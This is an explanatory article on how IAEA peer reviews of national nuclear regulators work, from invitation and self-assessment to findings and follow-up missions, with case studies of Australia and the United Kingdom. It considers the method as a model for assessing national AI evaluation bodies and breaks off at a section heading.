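# IAEA peer reviews of nuclear regulators as a model for assessing national AI bodies

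## What is an IRRS mission, and what does it examine?

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is a programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and verifies that states do not use it for weapons. When a government requests an IRRS mission, the IAEA recruits a team made up mostly of experienced officials from other countries' nuclear regulators. The team visits the host country, compares its regulation of nuclear and radiation safety with the IAEA's published safety standards, and writes a report of non-binding advice. A mission usually lasts nine to fifteen days, according to the IAEA's web page *IRRS home*. This method is called peer review because most of the reviewers do the same work in other countries.

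In November 2026 a mission went to Jordan, which has no nuclear power plant but does have a research reactor, radiation sources in hospitals and industry, and plans that may include small modular reactors (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework*, 2026). Twelve experts from twelve countries and three IAEA staff members reviewed the Jordanian regulator and the government's role in safety. They praised, among other things, the regulator's mapping of radon, a natural radioactive gas, in hard-to-reach places, and advised it to modernise its records.

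A nuclear regulator is the public authority that licenses and inspects those who run hazardous facilities or use radioactive material. It also writes the detailed safety rules and enforces them. An operator needs the regulator's authorisation to build or run a reactor, and the regulator's specialists first assess the operator's case that the plant will be safe. Its inspectors then visit, and if they find a violation, the regulator can order a repair or, in a serious case, stop the work. The operator remains responsible for running the plant safely throughout.

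Other countries have a stake in how well a nuclear regulator does its job. After the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Yet each state regulates the facilities on its own territory, and no international body can license a reactor or shut one down. People in neighbouring countries therefore bear part of the risk of a weak regulator but have no authority over it. Peer review lets foreign experts examine that regulator while the state remains responsible for regulation.

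### Safety reviews and safeguards inspections

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspectors, who verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Their work differs from an IRRS mission in almost every respect. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story carried by nuclear-news, reports that in October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran before the UN Security Council to give inspectors immediate access. The agency had been without access to key Iranian sites since the war of June 2025. In the summer of 2026, Grossi had said that the inspectors would first check whether the IAEA's seals on material were still intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters). He treated letting them in as a matter of complying with Iran's agreement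 with the United States.

An IRRS team looks for no hidden material and has no right of entry. Under Article III of its Statute the IAEA may apply its safety standards to a state's own nuclear activities only when that state asks, and the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, an information sheet on the service, describes a mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. A government that never invites one breaks no safeguards agreement. (Members of the European Union are a partial exception to the voluntary principle, because EU law obliges them to arrange international reviews of their regulators.)

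An IRRS mission is much like an audit in that reviewers compare a country's arrangements with written requirements and record where they fall short. It differs mainly in what follows, because the IAEA issues no certificate and imposes no penalty. Reviewers also accept that countries may organise their regulators in different ways, provided the arrangement works.

### The yardstick: three tiers of standards

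IAEA safety standards have three tiers. At the top, the Safety Fundamentals set out a basic safety objective and ten principles, one of which calls for a legal framework with an independent regulator. Below them, the Safety Requirements state what a country, a regulator or an operator must have in place, using "shall" statements. The Safety Guides, the lowest tier, use "should" statements to recommend ways of meeting the requirements, and a country may choose an equivalent measure instead.

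The main volume of requirements for the IRRS is the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), usually called GSR Part 1, short for General Safety Requirements. The IAEA calls it the backbone of the service. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013), since replaced by its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), sorted the 36 requirements in GSR Part 1 by addressee. Thirteen fall to the government, 21 fall to the regulator, and two concern international cooperation. The government must, among other things, give the regulator effective independence, which means the ability to decide on safety without pressure from those who promote or operate the technology. Reviewers use other volumes for subjects such as radiation protection, waste, transport and emergencies.

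The IAEA describes its safety standards as an international consensus on what a high level of safety requires. A foreign team therefore has some standing to criticise the host, because it is applying a text that the host's own experts may have helped to write. Using the standards also ties the review to what states have already agreed.

### How five services became one

Before the IRRS, the IAEA ran five reviews that touched on regulation. The International Regulatory Review Team looked at law and government in nuclear safety. The other four covered radiation safety and radioactive sources, the transport of radioactive material, emergency preparedness, and physical protection against theft and sabotage. The reviews overlapped because each had to establish whether the country had a proper legal framework and a regulator able to apply it. The agency's safety department drew up a combined service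 and presented it in 2005 to the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which states report to one another on the safety of their nuclear power plants. The IAEA's member states backed the idea that year, and the IRRS began in 2006. The agency still offers the emergency and physical protection reviews separately.

Demand for IRRS missions has held up. The IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide* reports more than eighty missions between 2006 and 2016, including the shorter follow-up missions that check on progress. The hundredth mission, to Hungary, took place in 2018 (IAEA, 2018), and the total had reached 149 by the end of 2024. That is roughly eight a year since the Hungarian mission, including the pandemic years. There have been fewer host countries than missions, because many countries have hosted more than one.

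An IRRS team has even reviewed the IAEA's internal system for regulating the safety of the radiation sources it uses in its own operations. The review took ten days in the autumn of 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

### The twelve modules

A review covers a set of subject areas, which the IAEA calls modules. The current list has ten core modules and two optional ones.

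| Module | Subject | What reviewers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government's responsibilities | Does the country have a safety policy, a sound law, and a regulator with independence and resources? |
| 2 | Global safety regime | Does the country take part in the safety conventions and share its experience? |
| 3 | The regulator's responsibilities | Do the regulator's structure and staff match its tasks? |
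| 4 | The regulator's management system | Does the regulator have orderly processes for its own work, and does it improve them? |
| 5 | Authorisation | On what evidence does the regulator grant or refuse a licence? |
| 6 | Review and assessment | How do its specialists test an operator's safety case? |
| 7 | Inspection | Does it inspect to a plan, with most effort on the greatest hazards? |
| 8 | Enforcement | What does it do when an operator breaks a rule? |
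| 9 | Regulations and guides | How does it write its rules and keep them up to date? |
| 10 | Emergency preparedness | Are the regulatory arrangements for an emergency in order? |
| 11 (optional) | Interface with nuclear security | Do safety measures and measures against theft or sabotage fit together? |
| 12 (optional) | New nuclear power programmes | Is a country that plans its first plant building the necessary institutions in time? |

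Modules 1 and 2 cover the state as a whole. A regulator cannot rewrite the statute that created it or increase its own budget, so a review of the regulator alone would miss the causes of some of its weaknesses. Modules 3 and 4 cover the regulator as an organisation. Every country needs the arrangements in these four modules, whether it has fifty reactors or only hospital X-ray machines and cancer clinics.

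Modules 5 to 9 cover the five core processes that make up the daily work of regulation. Reviewers look at each process for every type of facility and activity within the scope of the mission. They may, for instance, review inspection separately for power plants, waste stores and medical sources, so a country with a large and varied nuclear sector gives them far more to examine than one with a few hospitals. The team visits plants and clinics chiefly to watch the regulator's inspectors at work, and it does not certify that any reactor is safe.

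Reviewers assess module 12 against the IAEA guide *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*, which sets out what a country new to nuclear power should do and at what stage. Older mission reports number the modules differently. In 2013, module 12 covered the security interface, and module 11 covered additional subjects such as transport. Countries with nuclear power plants also had to complete an extra module on the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

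Alongside the modules, the team and its hosts hold policy discussions. The host chooses most of the topics, though the IAEA may propose some. Senior regulators use these discussions to talk through problems that may have no settled answer in the standards.

A full-scope mission takes in all ten core modules, the policy discussions, and every facility and activity that the country regulates. A host may leave some of these out if it gives reasons, and the mission then counts as limited in scope. The United States did so in 2010. Its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thought a full review too burdensome and asked for one of operating power reactors only, as its operations chief recalled in a paper to the commissioners, Gavrilas (2024), in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*. Research reactors, fuel factories, waste, transport and medical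 uses all stayed outside. (Gavrilas also lists module 11 among the parts that every host must cover, where the IAEA's own page makes it optional.)

The same paper records a limit that the host did not choose. While preparing for a possible second mission, the commission's staff considered a review focused on new technologies such as advanced reactors and new fuels. The IAEA replied that it could not support one, because the service reviews types of facilities and activities and the standards do not single out new technologies. For the remaining options, the staff proposed leaving out advanced reactors and fusion, partly for lack of specific standards, and raising some of these subjects in the policy discussions instead. A mission can still discuss a subject that lacks specific standards, but it has much less basis for assessing the regulator's work on it.

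### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The team's conclusions take three forms, which the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines closely.

A recommendation means that something a Safety Requirement calls for is missing, incomplete or inadequately carried out. The report must cite the requirement and name the party that has to act, which may be the government rather than the regulator. Recommendations also follow a fixed wording, which says that the regulatory body "should" take a given action.

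A suggestion identifies a possible improvement where the country already meets the requirement, such as using existing staff more efficiently. It also needs a documented basis, but this can be a Safety Guide or another IAEA document, and the wording is "should consider". The IAEA already distinguished suggestions from recommendations in its 2002 guidelines for the International Regulatory Review Team, which predate the IRRS.

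A good practice is an arrangement that is better than what the reviewers generally see elsewhere and worth copying. Fully meeting the requirements is not enough. The IAEA uses a lesser term, "good performance", for creditable work that falls short of a good practice, and all seven points of praise for Jordan were in this category.

Under these definitions, a recommendation must be based on a requirement, written as a "shall" sentence. If reviewers notice a weakness that no requirement covers, they can make a suggestion or discuss it, but they cannot formally find the country deficient. Applying the requirements also takes judgement, and two competent teams could disagree about whether an arrangement is "inadequately" carried out or merely open to improvement.

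Mission reports warn readers not to compare countries by their number of findings. The report on a 2017 follow-up mission to France, reproduced in *IRRS follow-up mission to France* by the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), states that the number of findings is "in no way a measure of the status of the regulatory body".

The American review shows why it is risky to compare countries by their number of findings. The 2010 team made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and identified 25 good practices. Two recommendations may have been an excellent result, but the team had not examined most of what the country does with radioactive material. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes the 2025 mission to China as a full-scope review of all facilities and activities by a 24-member team. A longer list of findings from such a review could simply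 reflect its wider scope. The definitions also do not fix how large a shortcoming one recommendation covers, so one team may report as a single finding what another would split into three. And a ranking by totals would reward governments for keeping their weakest areas out of scope. Sorting findings by subject is safer, and the IAEA does this itself to see where regulators most often struggle.

### Why compare AI bodies with nuclear regulators

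An AI evaluation body is a public institute or office that tests advanced AI models or assesses their risks, with or without legal powers over the companies that develop them. Like a nuclear regulator, it has to judge a technology that its developers usually know better than it does, it may lack the staff or independence to judge well, and its mistakes can harm people in other countries. A foreign government that wants to rely on its test results has little way to judge from outside how good the work behind them is. The IRRS has two decades of experience reviewing regulators themselves, separately from the technology they oversee. But it relies on agreed written requirements and experienced regulators from dozens of countries, and much of the difficulty in applying its method to AI is finding substitutes for both.

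## How does a mission run, from invitation to final report?

A government starts the process by sending a formal request to the deputy director general who heads the IAEA's safety and security department, usually two to three years before it wants the team to arrive. Governments commonly consult the agency informally first and receive a copy of the guidelines, according to the IAEA's *How to request an IRRS Mission*. The IAEA can also recommend a mission to a country it thinks would benefit, with a draft proposal attached.

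After the IAEA accepts an invitation, it appoints a staff coordinator, and the host names a liaison officer. Six to nine months before the visit, the coordinator and the team leader hold a preparatory meeting with the regulator's senior managers. They agree on the scope, the topics for policy discussion and the practical arrangements, and record them in terms of reference. Two months before the visit, the host sends the advance reference material, a package of documents in English that includes its self-assessment and a summary for each module.

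In 2018, for example, a mission reviewed Australia, which has no nuclear power plants but does have a research reactor, as well as hospitals and industries that use radioactive sources. The country has nine regulators. The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA) regulates federal bodies, and each of the six states and two territories regulates the users within its borders.

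| Step | Usual timing | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | 2–3 years before the visit | December 2015 |
| Self-assessment | Usually more than 9 months | Under way by April 2018 |
| Preparatory meeting | 6–9 months before the visit | 9–10 April 2018 |
| Advance documents | 2 months before the visit | September 2018 |
| Visit | 9–15 days | 5–16 November 2018 |
| Request for follow-up | 9 months before the follow-up | April 2022 |
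| Follow-up mission | 2–4 years after the visit | 16–24 October 2023 |

The usual intervals add up to between four and seven years from request to follow-up. Australia took seven years and ten months, and ARPANSA's *Independent review of regulatory activities* attributes the late follow-up to the COVID-19 pandemic. In the meantime, the country had set up a national radioactive waste agency, agreed with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and proposed a new regulator for them. The IAEA's follow-up team noted these changes, but its main task was to check progress on findings that were five years old. Such intervals suit facilities that run for decades. But developers of advanced AI replace their models within months, so an AI evaluation body reviewed on the same timetable might have dropped the methods the first team assessed before the follow-up team arrived.

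The host also decides when to request a mission. In November 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a second mission, limited to radioactive materials. Its secretary, Safford (2025), told the staff in *Staff Requirements* to wait three years before sending the request. At the usual intervals, reviewers would arrive in 2030 or 2031 and return between 2032 and 2035. The commission did not say when foreign reviewers might next examine its regulation of power reactors, which they last reviewed in 2014.

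### The self-assessment

Most of the preparation falls to the host, which spends the better part of a year comparing its own arrangements with the standards. The IAEA supplies a method and software for this called SARIS, short for Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety. Its questionnaires follow the IRRS modules, with further sets of questions for each type of facility and activity. (Countries planning their first nuclear power plant use a similar method for module 12.)

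The IAEA's *SARIS Guidelines* (2014) divide the work into five phases: preparation, answering, analysis, action planning, and implementation with follow-up. During preparation, senior managers commit the necessary staff time and appoint a project manager, who picks two teams.

The first team answers the questions. It should include junior staff as well as managers and specialists, and the IAEA advises that they work in groups rather than answer alone. Each answer must be factual and come with supporting documents. Under the guidelines, the team should also avoid "aspirational" answers, which describe improvements the regulator wants or plans but has not yet made. For example, if the question is whether inspectors work to an annual plan, the team should attach the plan or, if it exists only as a draft, say so.

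A second team, usually more senior, analyses the answers. As far as possible, its members should not have helped write them. They compare each answer with the relevant standard, ask for more evidence where the support seems weak, and list strengths and weaknesses. The project manager settles any dispute between the teams, so should not serve on either.

Senior managers then grade each topic from 0 to 3 (non-compliance, poor compliance, close compliance and good compliance). They should deal first with topics graded 0 or 1. For each weakness, a manager writes a work plan listing the actions and resources needed, and these work plans together form the action plan. The reviewers receive a first version of the action plan with the advance material, so they know before they travel what the regulator believes is wrong and what it intends to do.

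The method has safeguards against a flattering result. Managers must encourage staff to be "frank and honest" in a "blame-free environment", and must not influence either team. But the same managers appoint the project manager, who may discuss the answers with them before the analysts start work. The guidelines warn about undue pressure at this point but leave the regulator to resist it. A foreign reviewer who reads the finished answers cannot easily tell whether someone toned them down.

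All this takes a lot of work, even for a regulator that has done it before. When Gavrilas and her staff at the US commission asked regulators that had hosted more than one mission, nearly all replied that the later one took at least as much work as the first. Several could not reuse their old answers because the questions, the standards or their own rules had changed. The board that represents American states with their own radioactive materials programmes advised against hosting, saying it would burden those programmes too much. The host also pays the reviewers' travel costs.

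The IAEA has cut the number of questions in its self-assessment questionnaire by 75 per cent. Regulators at a workshop in October 2023 welcomed the cut but wanted the process streamlined further (the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*). They also proposed narrower missions, aimed at known gaps, for countries that had completed two full cycles. Egypt's regulator used a revised online version of the questionnaire to prepare for a mission planned for 2026, and its vice chair said the software helped departments coordinate (the IAEA's *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*).

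Preparing for a mission has value apart from the visit itself. Christopher Hanson, a US commissioner who voted for a full-scope mission and lost, expected a good part of the benefit to come from the preparation. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-24-0076* (2025), he argued that after extensive changes in rules and legislation, the self-assessment would give the regulator a comprehensive look at its own programmes and help preserve staff knowledge. The IAEA goes further in its SARIS guidelines, claiming that self-assessment often motivates improvement better than assessment by outside experts does. This is plausible, because people are less likely to dispute a weakness they have written down themselves.

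### Who the reviewers are

A team typically has 12 to 21 experts, depending on how complicated the host's system is and how much of it the mission covers. The IAEA's coordinator recruits them in consultation with the host to avoid conflicts of interest, so the host learns the proposed names well in advance. At the preparatory meeting for the Australian mission, the two sides discussed and provisionally confirmed the line-up. Consultation is a sensible way to catch a reviewer who has, say, worked for one of the host's operators, but it also lets the host object to someone it expects to be tough.

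The team leader is a senior regulator with long experience of IRRS missions. At least half of the other reviewers should have taken part in a mission before, either as reviewers or as officials of a country under review. The rest are newcomers, ideally with IAEA training. The initial course covers the review method, report writing, policy discussions, behaviour and timekeeping. Those who pass join a pool of experts from which the agency can recruit. The first three courses produced 120 such experts. Before a mission, reviewers can take an online refresher in nine parts, each ending with a test, and the whole team has a further briefing the day before the mission opens.

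The IAEA calls recruiting reviewers a continuous challenge. It runs about eight missions a year, some of them smaller follow-ups, and has to fill roughly a hundred places on them with people whose employers must release them.

The team that went to Australia had fifteen regulators from thirteen countries, three IAEA staff members and two observers from Singapore. Petteri Tiippana of Finland led it, with Laura Dudes of the United States as his deputy. Some of the regulators came from countries with large nuclear power programmes, such as France and South Korea, and others from Austria, Ireland and Norway, which, like Australia, have no nuclear power plants. Senior officers of Australia's regulator, ARPANSA, also serve on missions to other countries. Someone who reviews ARPANSA might therefore have an Australian reviewing their own agency a few years later, which could make reviewers fairer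 but also less blunt.

### How the team gathers evidence

The reviewers meet the day before the mission opens to compare their first impressions of the advance material, and the host's liaison officer joins them to explain the logistics. An entrance meeting with senior officials follows. In Australia, a government minister opened the entrance meeting, and a major general from the Department of Defence, which holds licences from ARPANSA, described the experience of being regulated.

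From then on the team works from documents, interviews and direct observation, and uses each to check the others. If an inspection manual looks complete, reviewers can interview inspectors to find out whether they know it and have time to follow it. They can also go along on an inspection to see whether inspectors examine equipment and records or simply accept what the operator tells them.

According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Australia* (2018), the reviewers interviewed staff of the federal, state and territory regulators and met officials from three federal departments. They watched inspections at the country's research reactor, a nuclear medicine plant beside it, a private company and a hospital. While there, they asked the licence holders' staff and managers how effective they found the regulation. Radioactive waste alone was stored at more than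 a hundred locations around Australia, so the team could learn something from these visits about how inspectors worked but very little about the condition of most sites.

The reviewers have much weaker powers than the inspectors they accompany. Under Australian law, ARPANSA's inspectors may enter and search premises, seize hazardous things and order improvements where necessary to protect people or the environment. The review team has none of these powers. It cannot inspect a plant on its own authority, compel the regulator to produce documents or impose penalties. A reviewer who noticed a dangerous fault could only report it to the people with authority to act. If a host withheld something, the team's main recourse would be to state in its report that it could not confirm the point. In Australia, the reviewers reported full cooperation throughout.

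Time is the other constraint. Gavrilas's staff assumed a two-week visit for every option they considered, from a narrow review of reactors to a full-scope mission. For the full-scope mission, they allowed for three or four more reviewers than the twenty who came in 2010. A wider review therefore relies mainly on more reviewers working in parallel and more reading beforehand.

### One finding, part by part

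The third recommendation to Australia concerned decommissioning, which means dismantling a closed nuclear facility and cleaning it up until it no longer needs regulatory control. Australia had shut down its HIFAR research reactor in 2007 and sent the spent fuel away for reprocessing. Eleven years later, nobody had begun to dismantle the reactor, which remained under a licence to "possess and control". Australia had already admitted in its self-assessment that no federal law provided for the cost of decommissioning.

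From these facts the team drew an observation, which states what is wrong. It wrote that the government "has not established a national policy and strategy for decommissioning", including its timing and financing.

Next the team gave its basis, which consisted of four passages from the IAEA's requirements:

- Requirement 10 of GSR Part 1, under which the government "shall make provision for the safe decommissioning of facilities".
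- A paragraph under the same requirement that makes decommissioning an essential element of government policy.
- Requirement 4 of GSR Part 6, the volume on decommissioning, which calls for a legal framework with clear responsibilities and financial assurance.
- A paragraph of GSR Part 1 that obliges the government to set out in law who must provide the money.

The recommendation is a single sentence saying that the Commonwealth (federal) government "should establish a national policy and strategy for decommissioning of facilities". The team addressed it to the government because ARPANSA cannot make national policy or appropriate funds. It sets no deadline and does not mention money, so a reader has to consult the observation and the cited requirements to learn what an adequate strategy would contain. The team used the idle HIFAR reactor as evidence of a gap in government policy and did not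 declare it unsafe.

A suggestion from the same mission shows how much judgement goes into the grading. Australia had no single document setting out its national policy and strategy for safety, although GSR Part 1 uses "shall" for this too. The reviewers suggested only that the government "should consider" writing one, because they found that existing laws and agreements already served the purpose. They found no equivalent for decommissioning. The distinction is reasonable, but a stricter team could have read the requirement literally and made a recommendation in both cases.

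### Policy discussions

Policy discussions produce no findings, unlike the review of the modules. The IAEA prefers topics that relate to its standards and are of some interest to other countries. The team leader and the coordinator also consider whether anyone on the team knows enough about the proposed topic.

Australia chose to discuss how to get nine regulators to apply the same rules. Reviewers from other federal countries described how their regulators share information and training and agree on common standards. Officials from the Australian states and territories supported the aim but said they were short of resources and would find it difficult to change legislation quickly. The mission report's account of the discussion lists experiences and ideas but assigns no tasks.

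The team also made the same problem a formal finding in its report. Its first recommendation cited three passages of GSR Part 1 and called on the federal government, together with the states and territories, to ensure a consistent level of protection across the country. Five years later, the follow-up team had to decide whether the governments had done so. No one had to report back on the policy discussion. The discussion is useful because officials can talk about possible remedies without creating an obligation for anyone.

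### From draft to follow-up

The reviewers write a preliminary report during the visit. The host comments on it and corrects errors, and the team hands over the final draft at the exit meeting. The national bodies involved then have a few weeks to check the facts again. The IAEA expects to complete the report within two months of receiving their comments, or about three months after the visit. Findings do not usually change at this stage, so a host that disagrees with one has to make its case during the visit.

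The final report goes to the government, which decides whether to publish it. The host then revises its action plan to include the team's findings. ARPANSA's *IRRS Action Plan*, for instance, has a separate section for the findings addressed to ARPANSA itself.

For the follow-up, the host first writes an account of what it has done about each recommendation and suggestion. A smaller team reads this, interviews the people responsible and declares each item open or closed. In Australia, seven regulators did this in nine days, again under Tiippana and Dudes. Having led the original mission, the two remembered what its findings were for, but they were also following up their own judgements.

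On decommissioning, the team learned that the new waste agency had commissioned a scoping paper and had funding to develop a strategy over four more years. HIFAR's operator had applied in May 2023 for a licence to begin the first phase of dismantling. The team left the recommendation open because the strategy was unfinished. But it closed a related recommendation, which called for a strategy to carry out national policy on radioactive waste, because it accepted that creating the agency met the intent. It did so even though there was still no site for a national waste facility, the government having just abandoned its chosen one after losing in court.

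### How much depends on the host's candour

ARPANSA (2018) explained in its summary of the advance material that all nine Australian regulators had assessed themselves, though the states and territories covered only a limited number of modules. The reviewers acknowledged in 2018 that many of their findings confirmed or elaborated on points the regulators had raised themselves.

Most of the Australian regulators told the review team that they had too few people for the work, and some said their staff lacked the technical competence for part of it. Based on these accounts, the team recommended that Australia's governments ensure the necessary competence and resources. The fifteen visitors would have struggled to establish a shortage across nine organisations in twelve days if the regulators had denied it.

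The team was to some extent repeating what its hosts already knew. But a regulator that complains about its own budget sounds self-interested, and the same complaint carries more weight when foreign regulators adopt it, tie it to an international requirement, address it to the government and come back to ask what happened.

This also gives a regulator a reason to be candid about problems that someone else has to solve, such as missing laws or funding. The regulator has less reason to volunteer its own failings, for example that its inspectors have grown too close to an operator or that it has put off a difficult technical question. It may also not recognise some of its weaknesses, and even an honest self-assessment would omit those.

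The team can catch some omissions. Experienced reviewers know where regulators often have trouble and can ask about it unprompted. They can also put the same question to a manager and an inspector, or hear from a licence holder, who sees the regulator from outside. These checks work best for finding gaps between what a regulator claims and what it does. They work less well when the regulator, the operators and the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, since none of them would think to question it.

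Missions take place in English, and hosts that work in another language have to provide translation and interpretation. Reviewers who do not know that language also depend on translation to read the regulator's internal files. In Australia, reviewers could read any document they were given without translation.

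## What do missions find, and do countries act on it?

The IAEA counted 38 IRRS missions in 38 countries between 2018 and 2022. Its breakdown lists 24 initial missions, 14 follow-ups and one extended follow-up, which can also cover subjects the original mission left out. These add up to 39, and the IAEA does not explain the discrepancy.

The agency sorted the findings by subject and published two lists. One gives the ten subjects with the most recommendations and suggestions, and the other gives the main subjects of findings still open after a follow-up. Neither list includes a count for each subject. The table groups related entries.

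| Subject | Among the commonest findings | Often still open after follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Yes | Yes |
| Staff numbers and competence | Yes | Yes |
| The regulator's management system | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection programmes | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning, waste and spent fuel | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing procedures | Yes | No |
| Emergency preparedness | Yes | No |
| The regulator's budget | No | Yes |
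| National policy and strategy for safety | No | Yes |
| Coordination between authorities | No | Yes |

Three of the ten common subjects concern written rules: radiation safety regulations, the process for drafting and revising regulations, and the rules on waste and spent fuel. A visiting team can find gaps in these quickly by comparing national regulations with IAEA requirements. It is much harder to tell in two weeks whether a regulator's engineers are good at judging an operator's safety case. Safety case assessment has its own module but appears on neither list. This may be because regulators generally do it well, or because reviewers cannot easily see when they do not.

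Effective independence does not appear by name on either list, although missions do make recommendations about it, as the IAEA noted in its review of nuclear safety in 2024. But a statute that declares the regulator independent meets much of the requirement on paper, and informal pressure from a ministry leaves few documents for a reviewer to find.

### What the pattern says about capacity

Missions often make findings about licensing procedures and emergency preparedness, but these are not among the main subjects of the findings that stay open. A regulator can rewrite its own licensing procedure, but it depends on others to resolve findings about laws, budgets and coordination.

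This explanation fits inspection programmes and management systems less well, because a regulator controls both. But both take staff time, and a regulator with too few people will put off either writing procedures or carrying out inspections. A single shortage can therefore produce several findings, such as out-of-date guides, an incomplete management system and no proper inspection plan. Anyone who reads the list as ten separate problems will think more things are wrong than really are, and will expect them to be easier to fix.

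### How many findings countries close

The figures for follow-up missions in the same period cover 669 recommendations and suggestions, of which the teams closed just under 85 per cent. Closure rates for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 per cent, and only four countries exceeded 90 per cent.

The IAEA's overall closure rate of 85 per cent is high for advice that nobody can enforce, but it includes findings closed without completed work. A follow-up team may close a finding under the standard formula of "progress made and confidence in effective completion in due time", or by issuing a new finding in its place. The IAEA does not report these cases separately in the overall figure, so the share of findings on which hosts had completed the work may be lower.

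A follow-up team relies heavily on what the host tells it, and nobody involved gains much from a low closure rate. The host wants credit for its efforts, the IAEA wants to show that its service works, and the reviewers may soon be hosts themselves. Teams do leave findings open, sometimes half of them, but the decision to close a finding is still a judgement by colleagues.

The rate also covers only countries that invited a team back. A government that has done little can postpone the follow-up or never ask for one, which keeps its neglected findings out of the calculation. Suppose that for every two countries with a follow-up there was one without, and that it had dealt with half its findings. If all three had started with the same number of findings, the combined rate would be 73 per cent instead of 85. The IAEA's analysis has no figures for countries without a follow-up, so the size of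 the bias is unknown.

Some host countries receive prompt follow-up missions. A team returned to Belgium in March 2026 to check on the findings of a 2023 mission (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*).

States also have to exchange national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and these should cover their response to peer review missions. For the 2026 meeting, reports were due in September 2025, other parties' questions by mid-December, and answers in March. Thirteen parties submitted no report, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026). Other governments can use their questions to press a state about neglected findings, but the state describes its own progress, and no team visits to check.

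### The United Kingdom, 2019 to 2024

A closure rate can include problems that a country already knew about, as the British reports show. After four missions focused on nuclear safety, the United Kingdom hosted the first review of its whole radiation safety system in October 2019, involving 16 regulators and 11 government departments. The team made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. Most concerned the regulators' internal processes, and the country had identified many of the problems in its self-assessment, according to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission 2019* (2020).

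Seven foreign regulators and three IAEA staff members came back for a week in January 2024. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024), gives a reason for each decision. Sorted by those reasons, the 43 findings look like this:

| | Recommendations | Suggestions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2019 | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Closed on action already taken | 10 | 7 | 17 |
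| Closed on confidence that the host would finish | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Closed and replaced by a new finding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left open | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Closure rate | 79% | 53% | 67% |

(An appendix to the report lists only 12 of the 14 open findings, but the main text is clear about the other two.)

Britain's overall rate of closed findings, 67 per cent, is well below the IAEA's average of nearly 85, although the 2019 team had described the British system as mature. Teams can differ in what they require before closing a finding, so the lower rate does not show that Britain takes less notice of advice than most countries. One team may accept a draft document where another insists on the final version. Britain's rate would have been 40 per cent if its review team had closed findings only on action already taken.

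Some of the closures reflect real changes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates radiation at most British workplaces outside nuclear sites. In 2019, employers needed its consent to use a high-risk radiation source but did not have to submit a safety assessment first. The reviewers objected. Since October 2023, applicants have had to submit an assessment, which HSE reviews before it inspects the site and grants consent for five years. Employers with an old consent have to reapply. The mission was probably a major reason for the change, because HSE drew up a business case specifically to implement the IAEA's recommendations.

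HSE calculated that it would need nine specialist radiation inspectors for the new process, but it had only five. The team closed the recommendation on consents but left the one on inspectors open.

Other closures look generous. The 2019 team had asked three regulators to set up a single register of radioactive sources and radiation-producing machines, with exact numbers, characteristics and locations. By 2024 the plan was for four registers instead. The team closed the recommendation because the regulators were filling them in and would give each other access, even though it noted that HSE's new database could be improved by adding those same details. Yet it left open a suggestion about licensing medical uses of radiation, partly because health regulators did not yet have access to HSE's database.

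The case with the most at stake concerned emergency planning. In 2019, reviewers found that the zones around British nuclear sites where authorities plan protective action did not fully meet IAEA requirements. The government reviewed its arrangements, concluded that they met the requirements and kept them. The 2024 team was not entirely convinced and warned that in the worst accidents, the British approach could delay protection against severe radiation injuries. Yet it closed the recommendation and replaced it with a suggestion that the government consider evaluating the matter further. The recommendation therefore counts as closed in the statistics, although the reviewers' concern remained.

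### The six new findings

The follow-up team made four new recommendations and two new suggestions:

- The UK government and the devolved administrations should ensure that all regulators have enough staff and money, and national policy should include a commitment to this.
- The UK government should amend regulations from 1971 so that a planned underground repository for radioactive waste will need a nuclear site licence.
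- The UK government should make it possible to recruit the experts HSE needs, including by offering competitive salaries.
- The Scottish government should do the same for the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA).
- HSE should consider using outside experts.
- The UK government should consider further evaluating how it would protect the public from severe radiation injuries in the worst accidents.

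The repository recommendation covers the unfinished part of an earlier recommendation. Parliament had changed the relevant act in 2023, but the government still had to amend the regulations, which it expected to take two or three years. The delay is unlikely to do much harm because construction is not expected to begin until the 2040s.

The recommendation on staff and money followed an earlier one on safety policy. In 2019 the reviewers asked for a single statement of national safety policy, and the government published one in April 2021. In it, the government said that the legal framework ensures "sufficient financial and human resources" for all regulators. The follow-up team closed the 2019 recommendation because the statement had been published. But it also learned that some regulators had cut back their oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given regulators extra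 duties without extra money. It therefore issued a new recommendation asking for the promised resources.

### Who could not hire, and why

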